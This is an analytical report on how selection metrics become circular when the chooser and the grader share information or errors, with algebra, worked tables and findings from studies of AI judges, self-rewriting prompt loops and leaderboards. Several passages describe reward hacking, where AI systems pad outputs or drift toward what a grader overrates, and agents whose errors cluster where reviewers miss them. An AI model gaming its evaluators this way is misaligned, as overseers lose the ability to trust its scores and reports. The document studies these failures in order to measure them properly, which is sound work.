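# Designing non-circular selection metrics by separating who chooses from who grades

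## What makes a selection metric circular

A selection metric measures how well a process picks. For example, a search engine picks ten documents out of millions, a bank picks borrowers from its applicants, and an AI system picks one of several drafts to show a user. The metric compares the quality of the picks with the quality of everything the process could have picked. It is circular when its result depends, wholly or partly, on information used in both the picking and the measuring. The result can then look like a discovery about quality when the set-up had determined it beforehand.

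The simplest case comes from search research. BM25 is a long-established formula for ranking documents by keywords. It scores a document higher the more often it contains the words of the query, with extra weight for rare words. A common measure of such a ranking is the share of its first ten results that are relevant, so someone has to decide which documents are relevant. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) shows the absurdity of defining the relevant documents as BM25's own top ten, which gives BM25 a perfect score. That score doesn't measure search quality, because BM25 would get it even if all ten documents were useless, and a better search engine would score lower for returning a different list.

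Dietz and colleagues allow one exception. An engineer who wants a faster program that returns the same results as BM25 should measure agreement with BM25, since agreement is the aim. The mistake is therefore to treat agreement with BM25 as a measure of relevance.

### Chooser, grader and pool

The circularity is easy to see with BM25 because the same formula is used for both selecting and measuring. It is usually harder to find because selecting and measuring look like separate activities. No established standard covers such metrics, and people in different fields who have encountered the problem use different terms for its parts, so this report uses plain words.

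Suppose a company asks an AI system for a report on whether a new supplier is sound. The system writes five reports, scores each one, and forwards the highest-scoring report to a human reviewer, who never sees the other four. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade research agents, notes that many evaluation and deployment pipelines similarly generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest score.

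The chooser is the person, model or rule that picks some items out of a larger set. In this example, it is the AI system together with its scoring step. The pool is everything the chooser could have picked, which here is all five reports. The grader is the person, model or test that measures the quality of items for the metric. The reviewer could be the grader, but would also have to read some of the reports that weren't forwarded. A second expert, a checklist of facts, or an AI judge (a language model that scores or compares outputs) could also be the grader.

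The company cares whether a report's conclusion is right and its evidence is real. This is the target quality, which the metric should capture. The system ranks its five reports by a proxy score, an imperfect measure of that quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes such a score as compressing many features into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) identifies two kinds of error in such scores, which may omit a requirement or include it but assess it wrongly.

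Wahi shows that miscalibration alone does not harm selection. If the system overrates every report by ten points, the order stays the same and the same report goes to the reviewer. Errors matter when they change the order within the pool or erase it. If all five reports tie at the top, for example, the system is choosing at random.

### What each measurement is for

The selection effect is the mean target quality of the chosen items minus the mean target quality of the pool. If an ideal grader would give the five reports 40, 55, 60, 65 and 80 points, the pool's mean is 60, so forwarding the best report gives a selection effect of plus 20 and forwarding the worst gives minus 20. Picking at random would average zero over many such tasks, so *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares an AI judge's pick with both a random pick and the best possible pick from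 the same candidates. The random pick shows whether the choosing added anything, and the best possible pick shows how much it could have added.

The forwarded report's grade alone can't show whether the choosing helped. A grade of 80 could come from excellent choosing in a pool that averages 60 or bad choosing in a pool that averages 90. The selection effect measures how much the choosing helped compared with picking a report at random, but not whether the reports are good enough to use.

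Adverse selection is a negative selection effect, meaning the chosen items are worse, on average, than the pool. Economists use the phrase for markets in which sellers know more than buyers, so bad used cars are over-represented among those for sale. Here it describes only the result, which doesn't require private knowledge or bad intent. For example, if the system's score rewards a confident tone, the system may well choose a report that leaves out inconvenient evidence.

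The worry is greatest when people use AI systems for work they struggle to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that optimising AI research agents for human approval concentrates their mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch, even when no agent is trying to sabotage anything. This doesn't by itself imply that forwarded work is worse than the pool it came from, but if they are right, the reviewer's approval is a poor way to tell whether it is.

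Reward hacking means raising a proxy score by exploiting its flaws rather than by improving target quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because the model that scores it associates length with quality. When a system's score rises, the question is whether the system got better at the task or, in Wahi's phrase, "better at satisfying the evaluator." Target quality may fall or stay the same while the score rises. This can happen even without training. A system that writes a hundred reports instead of five, then forwards the one with the highest score, is more likely to forward a report that scored well because of a flaw in the score.

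A positive selection effect does not rule out reward hacking. Suppose training has taught the system to pad its reports, which has made all five worse. The system may still forward the best of the five, and the selection effect would then be positive. Only a comparison with reports from before the training would reveal the harm.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

If the chooser and the grader can both recognise a sound report, both will give it high marks, so their scores should correlate. If the scores were unrelated, that would be a reason to doubt one of them. A high correlation therefore does not prove that the metric is circular. Agreement is a problem when it comes from anything other than the quality of the item, so independence means that their errors are unrelated, not that their scores are.

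Suppose one of the five reports relies on a source that does not exist, and the chooser rates it higher because the citation looks scholarly. A grader who tries to look up the source will mark the report down, but one who only reads the prose may be as impressed as the chooser. Both graders might agree with the chooser about the four honest reports, so only the fifth shows the difference between them. The part of a grader's error that is correlated with the chooser's error is the shared error, and the next section gives a formula for it.

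*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures error correlation between two models by counting how often they give the same wrong answer to questions both get wrong. On a question with four options, two models that err independently and are equally likely to pick any wrong option would match a third of the time when both are wrong. As the paper acknowledges, some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models with no common history can still match more often than that.

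### Six ways to share information

The chooser and the grader can agree for the wrong reason in at least six ways. The sections on evidence cover them in this order.

1. Chooser and grader use the same test data. A teacher picks the school quiz team by one quiz and then cites the scores from that quiz to show how strong the team is.
2. The grader knows what the chooser picked. A supervisor rates an employee's decisions after learning that the employee came top in a reasoning test.
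3. Outcomes are visible only for the chosen items. A bank finds out who repays among the people to whom it lends, and never finds out about the rest.
4. The choice itself causes the outcome. A bookshop puts a novel in its window, the novel sells, and the owner concludes that it was the right novel to display.
5. Chooser and grader have the same flaws. Two people learned history from one faulty textbook, and one of them marks the other's essay.
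6. Somebody optimises against the grader until its flaws come to light. A student discovers that the examiner gives more marks for longer answers, and pads.

Medicine has names for several of these, because studies of diagnostic tests compare a new test with a trusted reference test and the two are hard to keep separate. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) reviews them. A researcher who sets the new test's cut-off after seeing the data can pick the one that worked best in those patients, even if it did so partly by luck. This is the same mistake as in the quiz-team example, and publishing the winning score as the measure of the forwarded report's quality would repeat it with the five reports.

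The supervisor example comes from *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organisational psychologists. The text calls the problem criterion contamination. In radiology it is called diagnostic review bias, where a positive result on the new test may lead the reader of the reference scan to search harder for disease. Pavlou and colleagues also describe a more extreme form, incorporation bias, in which the new test is part of the reference. In one study of scans for blocked brain shunts, the reference was the surgeons' decision to operate, and the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. Pavlou and colleagues still call the design reasonable because no independent standard existed. Sometimes the only available grader is not independent, and the honest course is then to report the circularity.

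Whether an AI judge makes a metric circular depends on the text in its input. If that text includes the chooser's score, or the word "selected", the judge is in the supervisor's position. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) contrasts clinical trials, which decide in advance what an assessor may know, with AI evaluations, which often don't report the judge's input. Because a judge may need context to assess an answer properly, the paper suggests grading the same answers both blind and informed, then comparing the grades.

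When outcomes are visible only for chosen items, a selector can have a perfect record even if its choices are worthless. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that fits a lender. One applicant in ten has a certain feature, the lender accepts only those applicants, and all of them repay. The other nine in ten would have repaid too, so the lender's selection effect is zero despite its perfect record. Worse, a model retrained only on the accepted applicants will put as much weight on the feature as its settings allow, whereas a model trained on the full data would put none on it. In medicine, the same problem is called partial verification bias. If doctors order a biopsy only after a positive scan, the tumours that the scan missed are never recorded as misses, and the scan seems to catch nearly every tumour.

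A complete record would solve the lender's problem but not the bookshop owner's. The owner can look up the sales of every novel in the shop and still be wrong, because the window display helped sell one of them. Acting on a prediction can also make a correct one look wrong, as when a prediction of high disease risk, an example Valdrighi and colleagues mention, prompts early treatment that prevents the disease. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue for this reason that automated predictions in courts, hospitals and welfare offices are interventions, and that accuracy on past data is the wrong test of them. In the supplier example, the company acts on the forwarded report, works hard to make the new contract succeed, and then counts the success in the report's favour.

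A chooser and a grader can share flaws without any contact between them. If both are language models, for example, they may have learned from much the same text. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that an AI judge with the same biases or training data as the system under test will mistake sounding like a language model for meeting the user's need. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), on the automatic grading of reports, warns that circularity can arise unintentionally, through the same underlying model or even just a similar prompt. Adding judges helps less than it appears to, because the judges can share flaws too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the example of ten AI judges, eight of which prefer the same answer. If three of those eight share a blind spot, the vote provides less independent evidence than the count suggests.

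Optimisation against the grader is different because the grader and the system don't have to share flaws at the start. The company could hire a grader with no connection to its AI system, and the grades would be informative at first. If it then trains the system on those grades for a year, or keeps whichever version earns the best ones, the system's output will drift toward whatever this grader overrates. No part of the system has to understand the grader's weakness. As Wahi observes, retaining the outputs with high scores can be enough. This kind of independence declines with use, so the grader may be unfit to measure the system by the end of the year even if the grader itself hasn't changed.

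## The arithmetic of choosing and grading with shared errors

A little algebra on the supplier example shows how far a metric can drift from the truth. Every report in the pool has a target quality Q, which nobody observes directly. The chooser sees a score, S = Q + e, where e is the chooser's error on that report, and forwards whichever of the K reports has the highest S. The grader assigns a grade, G = Q + u, where u is the grader's own error. In this model, the K reports are independent draws, and Q, e and u are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and any relationship between them is a straight line plus scatter.

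The formulas use three statistics. Variance (var) is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation (sd) is its square root. Covariance (cov) is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high when the other is low.

### What the choosing gains

Let κ (kappa) be the expected highest value among K draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.51 for a hundred. On average, the winning score beats the pool's mean score by κ · sd(S). Hu and Tang (2026) use the same constant in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* to study AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. They warn that the common approximation √(2 ln K) works only for large K (for K = 4 it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03).

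Under joint normality, each extra point of S goes with cov(S, Q)/var(S) extra points of Q on average. The winner has κ · sd(S) extra points of S, so multiplying the two gives its expected lead in quality. The same step with G in place of Q gives its lead in the grade:

- gain in the chooser's own score = κ · sd(S)
- gain in target quality = κ · cov(S, Q) / sd(S)
- gain in the grade = κ · cov(S, G) / sd(S)

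The selection effect is the gain in target quality, and the metric estimates it with the gain in the grade. Because G = Q + u, the estimate is off by κ · cov(S, u) / sd(S). When the grader's error is unrelated to quality, cov(S, u) equals cov(e, u), the covariance of the two errors. The shared error is then e · cov(e, u) / var(e), the part of u that is a multiple of e. The rest of u is uncorrelated with the chooser's error and averages out.

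The formula for target quality is easy to check against data. A chooser who could see Q would gain κ · sd(Q), so the formula predicts that the fraction of this gain a real chooser captures equals the correlation between S and Q within the pool. A judge whose scores correlate with quality at 0.4 should therefore capture about 40% of the possible gain. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports both numbers for five AI judges, each picking the best of four answers to about 500 prompts. The correlations were 0.70, 0.47, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.23, and the judges captured 69%, 44%, 48%, 24% and 19% of the possible gain, respectively. This fit is better than the model's assumptions would suggest, since real scores aren't normal and AI judges often give tied ones.

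### Worked numbers

Suppose there are four reports, so κ is 1.029, and Q, e and u each have a variance of 1. If the chooser's error is uncorrelated with quality, var(S) is 2 and sd(S) is 1.414. The winner's score then exceeds the pool average by 1.46 points, but its quality exceeds the average by only 0.73. A grader whose errors are independent of the chooser's finds the correct lead of 0.73 on average. If the two errors correlate at 0.5, cov(S, G) rises from 1 to 1.5 and the metric shows a lead of 1.09, which is 50% too high.

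Suppose a company runs one AI judge twice, first to choose and then to grade. If half of the judge's error variance comes from stable tastes and half from run-to-run randomness, the errors in the two runs have a correlation of 0.5. Grading with a fresh run keeps the first run's random errors out of the grade, but the judge's tastes still affect both the choice and the grade.

In a worse case, the chooser overrates weak reports, perhaps because the AI system adds fewer caveats when it has found less evidence and confident reports score higher. Let var(Q) = 1, var(e) = 3 and cov(Q, e) = −1.5, so that the chooser overrates a report by 1.5 points, on average, for each point its quality falls below the pool's mean. Then var(S) = 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 and cov(S, Q) = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The winner's score is 1.03 above the pool's mean score, but its quality is 0.51 below the pool's mean quality, which is adverse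 selection.

| | Chooser's errors unrelated to quality | Chooser overrates weak reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the chooser's own score | +1.46 | +1.03 |
| Gain in target quality | +0.73 | −0.51 |
| Gain in the grade, independent grader | +0.73 | −0.51 |
| Gain in the grade, grader with half of the chooser's error | +1.09 | +0.26 |

The bottom right cell is the dangerous one because the metric has the wrong sign even though the grader isn't a copy of the chooser and the grades contain only half of the chooser's error. With these numbers, the sign flips once the grades contain more than a third of the chooser's error.

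No amount of noise alone can cause adverse selection. If the chooser's errors are independent of quality, making a report better can only raise its chance of winning, so the winners are at least as good as the pool on average, even if quality and errors aren't normally distributed. For the selection effect to turn negative in the model, cov(Q, e) has to fall below −var(Q), which means that the chooser's error falls by more than a point for each extra point of quality. A real finding of adverse selection therefore suggests that the chooser systematically likes something about bad reports.

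### Why self-grading never finds a bad choice

If the chooser's score also serves as the grade, the metric is κ · sd(S), which is positive whenever the scores differ, as they do in both columns of the table. Again, the result doesn't depend on bell curves, because the highest of five numbers can't be lower than their mean. A self-graded metric can therefore never show adverse selection, and a company can learn from a positive value only that its reports didn't all get the same score.

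Hu and Tang work out what this does to a system that repeatedly proposes changes to itself and keeps whichever version scores better on a test. Suppose a change truly lowers performance by one standard deviation of the test's noise. It will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the test overstates its effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the loss is logged as a gain of about half a standard deviation. If every proposed change is equally harmful and the system draws new test questions each time, performance falls steadily while every logged change appears to be a gain. Proposing more candidates per round makes this worse, because it is more likely that at least one will score well by luck. That is an extreme case, but Hu and Tang also found in real loops that scores on the selection test were well above accuracy on held-out items.

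### Why the winner disappoints

In the left column of the table, the winner's lead was 1.46 on the chooser's score but only 0.73 on the independent grade, because the chooser's errors were pure noise. With an independent grader, this drop could be mistaken for evidence that the system had gamed its score, which is the opposite error. The winner was still the best bet available.

The explanation is regression to the mean. The top scorer on a noisy measure is usually both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to an independent measurement. When quality and error have equal variances, half of any lead in S is luck. Plant breeders use the same arithmetic, which Hu and Tang borrow as the "breeder's equation". If half of the variation in height is heritable, plants ten centimetres taller than the field's average produce offspring about five centimetres taller than that average.

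Smith and Winkler (2006) described the effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. An analyst who estimates the value of several projects without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment. In their simplest example, three projects are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85, even though no other project would have been a better choice.

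When the projects differ, the disappointment shrinks but doesn't vanish. In their 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler report an average disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the analyst is right 92% of the time and the disappointment still averages 0.21. A simulation error had made these figures 0.22 and 0.05 in the original paper, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than that paper suggested. Because the disappointment is largest when the choice matters least, it is a poor measure of how badly anyone chose.

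In the report model, the gap between the score's gain and an independent grade's gain is κ · cov(S, e) / sd(S). If the chooser's errors are unrelated to quality, cov(S, e) equals var(e), so the gap is positive whenever the chooser makes errors. The gap also grows with the size of the pool. If the system writes a hundred reports instead of four, the winner's lead in score rises to 3.55 and its lead in quality to 1.77, so the gap widens from 0.73 to 1.77 even though the forwarded report is better. Neither a gap nor a growing gap is therefore evidence of reward hacking. The gap can also be negative if the chooser understates real differences between reports and adds little noise.

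The usual remedy is to shrink each score toward the pool's mean by the share of its variance that is noise. When that share is half, the winner's lead shrinks from 1.46 to the correct 0.73. But this remedy requires knowing how the errors behave. In the adverse case the right multiplier is −0.5, and assuming that the score is merely noisy would not lead anyone to a negative multiplier.

### What would show reward hacking

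Since a gap is not enough, the evidence has to come from quality itself. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true goal under the "base policy", meaning the system's behaviour before anyone optimised it for the proxy. It defines reward hacking as optimising for that proxy and ending up with lower true performance than the base policy had. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally, but a driving policy optimised for average speed does worse on the true goal than typical human drivers do. In the supplier example, the base policy is a random pick from the pool, so the test is whether the forwarded reports are worse than randomly picked ones.

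Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a different sign of trouble, a range in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. This can reveal a decline while quality is still above the starting point. Neither sign catches every problem, as the padding example showed, where training had made the whole pool worse. A definition that did might be too strict to be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that Laidlaw's threshold is less strict than an older definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues. According to Aouad and colleagues, a non-trivial proxy is safe under Skalse's definition only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, which hardly any real score will do.

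The bell-curve model can't produce Laidlaw's kind of hacking. If S and Q correlate positively in the pool, the selection effect is positive and keeps growing with K. Something has to go wrong among the very highest scores. Suppose that one report in a hundred is broken in a way that the chooser loves. Its quality is −3 but its score is 8, far above any ordinary report, and the other ninety-nine behave as in the left column of the table. Across the whole pool, score and quality still correlate at a respectable 0.45. The expected quality of the forwarded report is then:

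| Reports written | Expected quality of the one forwarded |
|---|---|
| 1 (a random pick) | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.62 |
| 100 | −1.25 |

A pool of four reports rarely contains a broken one, but a pool of a hundred contains at least one 63% of the time, and whenever it does, the chooser forwards a broken report. An audit using pools of four would show that the chooser is useful, but not how often it forwards a broken report from a pool of a hundred.

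How far selection can usefully go depends partly on how much data the scorer was trained on. Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the comparisons and also stood in for true quality. The largest true gain from each reward model, at its best pool size, grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Because this growth is so slow, a little more training data for the scorer is unlikely to be enough for a company that expands its pool a thousandfold.

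### Independence, given quality

Requiring errors, rather than scores, to be unrelated means that once target quality is known, the grade gives no further information about the choice. For example, if two reports are equally good and the chooser forwarded only one, the grader should give both the same grade on average.

In causal terms, quality should be the only thing that connects the choice and the grade. Quality affects the score, the score determines the choice, and quality separately affects the grade. This condition fails if the choice affects the grade, as when the grader sees the word "selected". It also fails if the errors in the score and the grade have a common cause, such as the same test items or training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes this problem in AI judges, which mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake.

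The condition protects against bias, but a useful grader's grades must also rise with quality. Someone who grades by tossing a coin satisfies the condition and finds a selection effect of zero for every chooser.

Some designs guarantee part of the condition. Online companies often decide on a product change by its effect on a fast measure, because the outcome they care about, such as a customer's spending over several years, takes too long to measure. If they estimate both effects from the same customers, a few big spenders who land in the test group by luck will raise both estimates. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, writes the observed covariance of the two effects as the true covariance plus the covariance of their sampling errors. Randomly splitting each experiment's customers into two halves, then using one half to make the decision and the other to measure the payoff,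 makes the second term zero. In an archive of 262 experiments, using the same customers for both raised one method's measured reward from 0.249 to 0.562.

Splitting works here because the errors come from which customers happened to be in the sample. It would not fix a flaw built into both measures, such as counting refunded purchases as sales. Shared error can also make a grade unreliable and still help with choosing. Provenzano found that fast measures that shared more of it tended to be better guides to long-run spending, and that subtracting it made the ranking of those measures worse.

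A company can't tell from scores and grades alone whether the condition holds. Suppose that over thousands of reports S and G each have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1.5. Quality might have a variance of 1, with errors that correlate at 0.5, or a variance of 1.5, with independent errors. The data would look identical, but forwarding the best of four reports raises average quality by 0.73 in the first case and 1.09 in the second. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this in general for panels of AI judges, however many judges there are. Anything that all the judges wrongly reward could be relabeled as quality without changing any score. Adding judges may also provide little independent information, since the nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) were equivalent to about two independent ones.

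Only outside evidence about quality can separate the explanations, but the reference that provides it may be noisy. Afrin and Shihab point out that the reference's noise enters every judge's measured error, so the judges appear to share an error even if they don't. Two references with independent errors would solve this, but they are hard to find. The pair they tried, from different model families, correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where at least one of them must have been measuring something other than quality.

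### Which grading errors cancel

The grader doesn't have to be accurate in every respect, because many errors cancel when chosen reports are compared with random ones from the same pool. Suppose the chooser's only error is that it favors long reports, that length is unrelated to quality, and that quality and this error each have variance 1, as before. Picking the report the chooser scores highest out of four then gives an average true gain of 0.73. The table shows the average gain that graders with different faults would find.

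| The grader's fault | Chosen minus random |
|---|---|
| Grades every report five points too high | 0.73 |
| Makes random slips | 0.73, with more scatter |
| Likes British spelling, which is unrelated to length and quality | 0.73 |
| Makes all differences in quality look half their real size | 0.36 |
| Likes long reports, half as much as the chooser does | 1.09 |
| Dislikes long reports to the same degree | 0.36 |
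| Adds half a point to any report marked "selected" | 1.23 |

Constant errors cancel because they affect both groups equally. Errors correlated with what the chooser likes don't cancel, and they can bias the metric in either direction. If the chooser likes long reports, a grader who strongly dislikes them could find adverse selection where there is none, so a grader with opposite tastes is no substitute for one with unrelated tastes.

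An error that is constant within a task also cancels if the chosen and random items come from the same task. Afrin and Shihab show this for a judge that is lenient on some prompts and harsh on others. But such leniency does distort the correlation that people often cite as evidence that a judge is reliable. In the main test in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, which used 5,000 prompts, one judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. The judge's scores reflected which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help choose between four answers to the same prompt, and selecting with them captured 21% of the possible gain.

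Pass-or-fail grades behave similarly. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that an AI judge that is equally accurate on both groups only rescales the difference between them, while a judge whose accuracy depends on the group can reverse it. Suppose that 60% of chosen reports and 70% of random ones are sound, and the judge passes 90% of sound reports and 20% of unsound ones. It passes 62% of the chosen reports and 69% of the random ones, so the metric correctly shows that the chosen ones are worse. Now suppose that the chosen reports are so polished that the judge passes half of the unsound ones among them. It now passes 74% of the chosen reports, so they look better than the random ones. Schultzberg notes that grading more reports would only make this wrong answer more precise.

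### Looking only at what passed

Companies often keep only the forwarded reports, which creates false patterns even if the grader is perfect. For example, a pool of 400 reports might contain 100 that are sound and polished, 100 that are only sound, 100 that are only polished, and 100 that are neither. If a filter drops the last group, all 100 remaining unpolished reports are sound, but only 100 of the 200 polished ones are. An analyst who sees only the remaining reports will conclude that polish is a warning sign, even though polish and soundness are unrelated in the full pool.

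Statisticians call a variable like "passed the filter" a collider, because two causal arrows run into it. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* gives an example with ear and throat infections that occur independently. Among patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic, someone without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, since something must have brought them there. In hospital samples, this is called Berkson's bias. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* contrasts colliders with confounders, which are common causes. Failing to adjust for a confounder can mislead an analyst, but so can adjusting for a collider, and restricting the data to cases that passed the filter amounts to adjusting for it. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) dispute, for large health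 studies, the common assumption that a selected sample gets associations about right even if it gets averages wrong.

Choosing the best of four has the same effect as the filter. If quality Q and the chooser's error e are independent in the pool and have unit variances, they correlate at −0.34 among the winners, because a better report needs less overrating to win. An auditor who looks only at forwarded reports will find that the chooser overrated the weaker ones most. This resembles the adverse case, even though the chooser's errors are unrelated to quality in the pool. The score will also look less useful than it is, because its correlation with quality drops from 0.71 in the pool to 0.57 among the winners.

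The remedy is to grade some items regardless of what the chooser thought of them. Schultzberg recommends this for companies that launch or drop product changes based on an AI judge's scores. Once companies rely on the scores, they stop running the experiments that would reveal a weakening link between score and outcome, so Schultzberg would still send a random fraction of the changes to a full experiment. An analyst could likewise grade a random 80 of the 400 reports, including dropped ones, and would find polished and unpolished reports equally sound, apart from sampling error.

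## Experiments that choose and report on the same test items

The simplest way for a chooser and a grader to share errors is to use the same test items. A candidate that was lucky on those items is more likely to win, and the same luck then raises its reported score. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis or "double dipping", terms that a 2009 paper by Kriegeskorte and colleagues made widely known in the field. A brain recording covers many places and moments, and researchers often don't know in advance where an effect will appear, so they may be tempted to find the largest difference between two conditions and then test whether that same difference is significant. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes an early study that did this openly: "Time windows were chosen after inspection of difference waves." A difference wave is one condition's average recording minus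 the other's, so the researchers had looked at the result before deciding where to test it.

Noise alone can produce an apparent effect this way. Suppose a recording covers 100 independent regions and the two conditions don't differ in any of them. The measured differences will still vary by chance, and the largest will average 2.5 standard errors. It will exceed 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, 92% of the time. In a new recording, the same region would exceed that threshold only 2.5% of the time.

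Researchers can make this mistake without looking for the largest effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes researchers who measure how often neurons fire before and after a treatment and find no overall change. They then divide the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. If the measurements are only noise with a standard deviation of 1, the quieter half averages 0.8 below the mean before the treatment and returns to the mean afterwards, an apparent rise of 0.8. The other half shows an equal fall.

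### A loop that keeps whatever scores better

Some AI systems now make such choices automatically, many times in a row. Hu and Tang studied a loop in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop scores each version on a fixed set of selection items and adopts the best one if it outscores the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 items that the loop never used. The tasks were sorting questions by the kind of answer they require (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

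In exploratory runs that scored every candidate on held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the model and task, improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. The loop was therefore choosing among many harmful rewrites, any of which could score well on a small test by luck.

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before starting the main study. They ran each version of the loop eight times in each of four settings, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. In the table, the gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction, and the excess is the final score on the selection items minus held-out accuracy. Both are in percentage points.

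| Setting | Gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The loop's selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy with 16 selection items, but only 1 to 5 points higher with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). Banking77 was also the most extreme case, because with 16 items the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy didn't improve. Using more selection items made the reported score more accurate, but it led to better instructions only on TREC.

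Newer models and better starting points didn't remove the problem. When Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction and used 16 selection items, its score on those items rose by 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and was unchanged on Banking77. Hu and Tang found the same pattern in GEPA, a published tool for improving instructions. When restarted from its own best program with 16 validation items, GEPA appeared to gain 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. This doesn't cast doubt on GEPA's published results, because its developers used separate test sets for them.

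Hu and Tang tested three rules that require more evidence before adopting a change: a standard significance test, a rule that chose on half of the selection items and confirmed on the other half, and a threshold calibrated on earlier runs. None reliably beat greedy acceptance, which adopts any version that scores higher. With 16 items, final held-out accuracy was 2.1 points lower with the calibrated threshold than with greedy acceptance (standard error 1.1), and 1.6 points lower with the confirmation rule (standard error 1.2). The significance test was so strict that it adopted only two changes in eight runs on TREC with the smaller model, compared with 22 for greedy acceptance, and it lost about half of the gain.

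Greedy acceptance may do well because it becomes stricter once an instruction has won partly by luck. Later candidates then have to beat that instruction's inflated score on the same items, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in. Lock-in would explain why, with 16 items, the measured gains from later changes were too high by only 5.2 points on average, when Hu and Tang's model for fresh items implied 9.7. But they didn't isolate the cause. The greedy loop chose about as well as the alternatives, even though its own score was a poor measure of its progress.

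Measuring the progress properly takes comparatively few resources. The next table shows how far different estimates of the loop's total gain were from the held-out gain, across 151 runs with 16 selection items. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which counts both bias and scatter.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
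| The loop's own score, shrunk | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 untouched items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 untouched items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 untouched items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Each untouched item needs two evaluations, one for the first instruction and one for the latest. With 64 items, this takes a tenth as many evaluations as the loop uses for choosing, and it removes the bias. A single estimate is still off by about 6 points, and the average true gain in these runs was only 6.2. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. The items also have to stay untouched. If a company runs ten loops and keeps the one with the best result on the 64 items, it has used those items for selection.

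### How much luck is at the top of a leaderboard

People who choose a model from a public leaderboard face the same problem, since the score that put a model first is also the score they read. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much the top score was overstated on 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software problems. In a February 2026 snapshot, two of the benchmark's 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%. The estimated overstatement was 0.9 points, so their corrected score was 78.3%.

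New leaders often win by less than that. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues couldn't clearly separate the two leaders from eleven other entries. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest corrections were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the overstatement requires about four times as many tasks.

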